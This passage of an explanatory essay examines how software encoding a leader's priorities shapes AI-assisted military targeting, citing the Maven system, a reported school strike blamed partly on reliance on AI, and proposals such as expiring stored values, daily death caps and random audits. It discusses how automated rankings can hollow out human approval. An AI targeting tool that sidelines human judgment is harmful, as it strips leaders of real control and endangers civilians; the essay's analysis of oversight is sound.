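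Stored values also go out of date. A new leader shouldn't inherit the old one's rates, and an alliance may become much more important after an election or a treaty. It would help if the rates expired after, say, six months. The software could then stop ranking options until the leader had confirmed her rates, but keep showing the estimates. The estimates need dates too, because even sound priorities will give bad results if the figures for enemy defences are a year old.

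The greatest danger is that stored weights make the decision automatic. If software ranks the plans by the leader's own rates and she has two minutes to decide, approving the first one may seem like the only sensible thing to do. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a September 2026 congressional hearing on AI in war that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that the person pressing it would always have the time or information to challenge the recommendation.

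One safeguard is to let a tool use a leader's stored values to stop an attack without asking her, but never to start one. The tool could hold back any strike expected to exceed her limit on civilian deaths, while a strike that scored well would still need an order. Defensive weapons need separate rules because holding fire can also kill people, for instance when a ship has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile.

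Another safeguard is to cut the display down to the flip points closest to the leader's current priorities. Kern and colleagues warn that systems full of raw data can add to the mental load on people who already have too much to deal with. With the stored rates for the island, the blockade loses if the leader values a percentage point of war risk at less than about 23 deaths instead of 30, or an ally at less than about 13 instead of 40. The first change is much smaller, so the short display could look like this:

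| What to ask | Choose the blockade if |
|---|---|
| How many deaths would you accept to cut the chance of a wider war by one percentage point? | More than about 23 |
| How likely is the blockade to start a wider war? | Less than 6.7% |

The leader can answer the first question, and her intelligence chief can answer the second. If both answers differ from the stored figures, the staff has to recalculate.

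The staff should choose the nearest flip point by comparing each one with the plausible range of its estimate. The blockade also loses if its deaths rise from 600 to 680, which is a smaller percentage change than a rise in war risk from 4% to 6.7%. But if the experts put war risk anywhere between 1% and 10% and are fairly sure about the deaths, they are more likely to be wrong about war risk. The staff should set the rule for choosing flip points before the crisis. Otherwise, an officer could leave out the one question that counts against a favourite plan. The display also needs a line for any hard limits, because the raid would never come up under any exchange rate.

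### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 war with Iran shows that a leader can personally decide on few of the strikes in a fast campaign. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A president who spent one minute on each target would have needed nearly 17 hours to review them.

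Someone else therefore has to apply the leader's priorities, and the software affects how they do it. Autonomy Global's *AI-Powered Target Bank Warfare*, an article on a trade site, describes AI that suggests hundreds or thousands of targets and ranks them by importance. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that in public demonstrations, users compare ways to strike a target by operational constraints such as time to strike. If the comparison omits allied support or the risk of a wider war, an officer could follow the display correctly without weighing those factors as the leader would.

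Maven also has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A leader can't brief them all, so her limits would have to be in their orders and in the software itself. Keeping track of the software will be difficult. A defence official told Defense One that governing all the military's AI agents would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

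A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike doesn't cap the total, which matters more when faster tools allow more strikes. If planners expect one civilian death for every five strikes, going from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 raises the expected toll from 20 deaths a day to 200. A leader whose forces adopt faster tools should therefore set a limit for each day or for the whole campaign, and require a new decision when the running total, which software can easily track, reaches it.

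Newsweek also reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If planners don't know that a building is a school, even a very strict limit on civilian deaths won't stop the strike.

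Leaders have most control over the decisions that come before targeting. They can decide whether to fight, what the war is for, which kinds of target to spare and how many civilian deaths should trigger a review. But the time for these decisions may shrink too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that AI could let the US military reconsider its 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties. If the cycle fell to 24 hours, a change in the leader's priorities could reach pilots sooner, but ministers would have less time to question a day's plan before it began. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* lists time as the most compelling measure of how well AI works in targeting, and officers who share that view may see any pause as a failure.

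Checking a sample of strikes afterwards would give the leader some control without slowing each strike. Her office could pick 20 of the day's 1,000 strikes at random and have independent analysts check whether officers had applied her limits and exchange rates. If officers had misapplied them in one strike out of ten, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one such strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and military ethicist who also spoke at the September hearing, urged policymakers to ask whether people can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. To make the sample useful, the software has to save the estimates and alternatives that the officer saw at the time. The leader could then correct her orders for the next day, but the strikes under review would already have been carried out.
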